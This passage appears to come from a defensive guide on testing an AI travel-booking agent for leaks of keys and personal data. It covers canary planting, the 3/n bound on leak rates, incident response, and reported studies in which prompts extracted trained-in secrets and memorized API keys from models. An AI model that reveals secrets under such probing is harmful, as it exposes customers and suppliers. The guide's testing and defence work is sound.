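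To check the search, the tester plants a canary in each store, in each form, and confirms that the scanner finds every copy. This matters with scan-for-secrets because the tool prints nothing when it finds nothing and silently ignores a named file that doesn't exist, so a typo in a log file's name looks like a pass. The tester then deletes the planted copies and uses new canaries for the real runs.

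### How much a clean result shows

Suppose the agency runs n independent sessions and none of them leaks. If each session had probability p of leaking, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 2.996. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who had not yet seen a certain complication, for samples of more than 30 patients.

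In SlotGuard's main test, Xia and Park found no leaks among 852 planted credentials in 200 sessions. The upper bound on the leak rate depends on what counts as a trial. It is 0.35% (3/852) if each credential is a trial and 1.5% (3/200) if each session is.

Sessions are the safer unit because the formula assumes independent trials. Credentials in one session share a transcript and software state, so a single fault can expose several of them. The choice of unit makes a large difference for the simpler treatments in the same experiment. With typed labels, 23.5% of the credentials leaked, but at least one leaked in each of the 200 sessions.

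Even sessions may not be fully independent. If a tester generates 200 sessions from ten templates, those sessions may reveal little more than ten would.

For an agency with 200 bookings a day, a bound of 1.5% allows up to three leaking sessions a day. To bring the bound down to 0.1%, or at most about one leaking session every five days, the agency would need 3,000 clean sessions. That is practical if a program runs the sessions, since nobody has to read the transcripts to find a canary.

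The bound applies only to work that resembles the test. If real customers attach scanned documents and the test customers didn't, the bound doesn't cover scanned documents. A random sample can also miss rare events. If one session in 500 crashes, a random set of 200 sessions has a 67% chance of containing no crash at all. The tester should cause crashes deliberately and report them separately. For example, 300 crashes with no leaks would give an upper bound of 1% on the leak rate for sessions that crash.

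The formula doesn't work for hand-picked probes, because they aren't a random sample. It would give an upper bound of about 19% for the 16 probes of the Corvic vault, but Kenney and colleagues write that no confidence interval is meaningful for their design. Hand-picked probes are still worth running, because they can check a dangerous route that ordinary sessions seldom use.

A low leak rate in ordinary sessions also gives limited protection against an attacker, who can keep trying until something works. Feng and Stiller measured how easily a tester can miss the prompts that cause leaks. They trained models to hold made-up secrets and refuse to reveal them, then tried all 4,096 prompts in a fixed set for each secret. Of 48 combinations of secret and model version, 30 leaked on at least one prompt. A tester who tried 256 prompts at random would have missed every leak in about 41% of those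 30 cases.

Most of the misses came from 13 cases in which seven or fewer prompts worked. If only one of the 4,096 prompts causes a leak, a tester has to try 3,892 of them to have a 95% chance of finding it. After 256 random prompts with no leaks, a tester can be 95% confident only that no more than 46 of the 4,096 would cause one.

These secrets were in the models' weights, so the leak rates don't apply to a booking agent. The arithmetic still applies, and it is a reason to prefer designs that don't depend on the model's behaviour. Feng and Stiller point out that a guarantee for every prompt requires either checking every prompt or making a sound argument based on how the system is built. If the harness never puts the airline key in the context, no prompt can make the model repeat it. Canary testing is then easier, because it only has to check that the software follows the design.

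### Signs of failure after a pass

A design can pass every test and start leaking a week later. Some signs are easy to recognise:

- An error message contains the value. The airline may have changed the wording of its errors from "invalid passport number" to a version that quotes the number.
- A tool returns the key it received. This can happen when a developer adds a "show connection settings" tool for the support team and the agent can call it too.
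- A log has a field that didn't exist during the test. The search covered the old fields, and nobody has checked what goes into the new one.
- The model mentions something it shouldn't know, such as the last four digits of a card.
- The airline receives a placeholder instead of a passport number. This isn't a leak, but a developer in a hurry may fix it by giving the model the real number.

Changing how the model runs can also change the result. When Feng and Stiller sent prompts in groups of eight instead of one at a time, one of the 48 combinations went from safe to leaking. The agency should test with the settings it uses for real bookings.

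It should also repeat the test automatically whenever somebody changes the harness, a tool, the model or the logging. The airline can change its replies without warning, so it is also worth making a daily test booking for an invented customer.

### What to do after a leak

Suppose a search of the monitoring service finds a trace from a real booking. It contains the airline key, a traveller's passport number and the note about her knee. The agency should respond in this order:

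1. Revoke the key. The airline disables it, and the agency checks that the airline now rejects it. The leaking tool shouldn't get the new key yet, because it would leak that one too, so staff may have to make bookings by hand for a while. Waiting for proof of theft is a mistake. In the Dragos study, as McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, emphasises, thieves tested stolen keys within hours.
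2. Find the copies. The agency searches every store in the inventory for the exact values, in all their forms. It should use an ordinary program, since pasting a passport number into an agent's chat would create more copies. For each copy, somebody notes where it was, how long it had been there and who could read it, and only then deletes it.
3. Check for use. The airline's access records show every request made with the key, and the agency compares them with its own bookings. A clean record doesn't prove that nobody copied the key. If the airline also records rejected requests, the revoked key works as a canary, because any later attempt to use it shows that somebody has a copy.
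4. Ask suppliers to delete their copies. The request should identify the records by time and request number, so that it doesn't spread the values further. It should also cover backups, exports and the suppliers' own suppliers.
5. Fix the route. The agency then adds a canary for that route to its test plan and runs the whole plan again. Clean sessions from before the fix don't count towards the new 3/n bound.
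6. Notify the people affected. These include the airline, the traveller and any other customers whose data the key could open. Some data protection laws allow only a few days from discovery, so somebody should start preparing the notice while the search is still going on.

There is a precedent for revoking credentials before the extent of a leak is clear. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and applications, detected unauthorised access to stored secrets. It advised affected users to replace their credentials, although its disclosure didn't establish that the intruders had taken every secret. Kenney and colleagues also recommend practising in advance how to revoke and replace credentials. An agency that first learns during an incident that three other programs use the same key will hesitate to revoke it.

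Two of the six steps mostly disappear when the leak involves personal data:

| Step | Airline key | Passport number | Note about the knee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke | Takes minutes | The traveller can apply for a new passport | Impossible |
| Find the copies | Exact search | Exact search | A person or a model has to read for meaning |
| Check for use | The airline's access records | Only if a fraud comes to light | Impossible in most cases |
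| Ask for deletion | Less urgent once the key is dead | Important | The main remedy |
| Fix the route | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Notify | The airline and exposed customers | The traveller | The traveller |

Notifying the traveller matters more when personal data leaks than when a key does, because she may be the only person who can still do something, such as watch for fraud in her name or decide what to tell an employer. The agency and the airline can stop further use of the key without her help.

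The agency can confirm deletion only in places it can search. It can scan its own logs and backups again and try to retrieve stored records from its suppliers, but it has to rely on the suppliers' assurances about their internal logs. Kenney and colleagues list deletion guarantees among the properties of the Corvic vault that they didn't verify.

Public copies of a leaked secret are difficult to remove completely. They can survive in a project's version history and in forks, which are independent copies of the whole project. After developers removed credentials from the skills in Chen and colleagues' study, the credentials remained in more than 50 forks.

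Copies in a model's weights can outlast all the others, but revoking a key makes its copies harmless. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) prompted three released models to write code and obtained API keys from each: three from Qwen3-27B, two from Claude Haiku 4.5 and one from GPT-Codex 5.3. GitHub searches found all of them in public code, so the models hadn't made them up. The paper didn't test whether the keys still worked.

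The notice to the traveller should distinguish between copies the agency has confirmed are gone, copies a supplier says it has deleted, and copies that may still exist. Any copy a thief took belongs in the last group, because nobody can confirm that the thief has deleted it.
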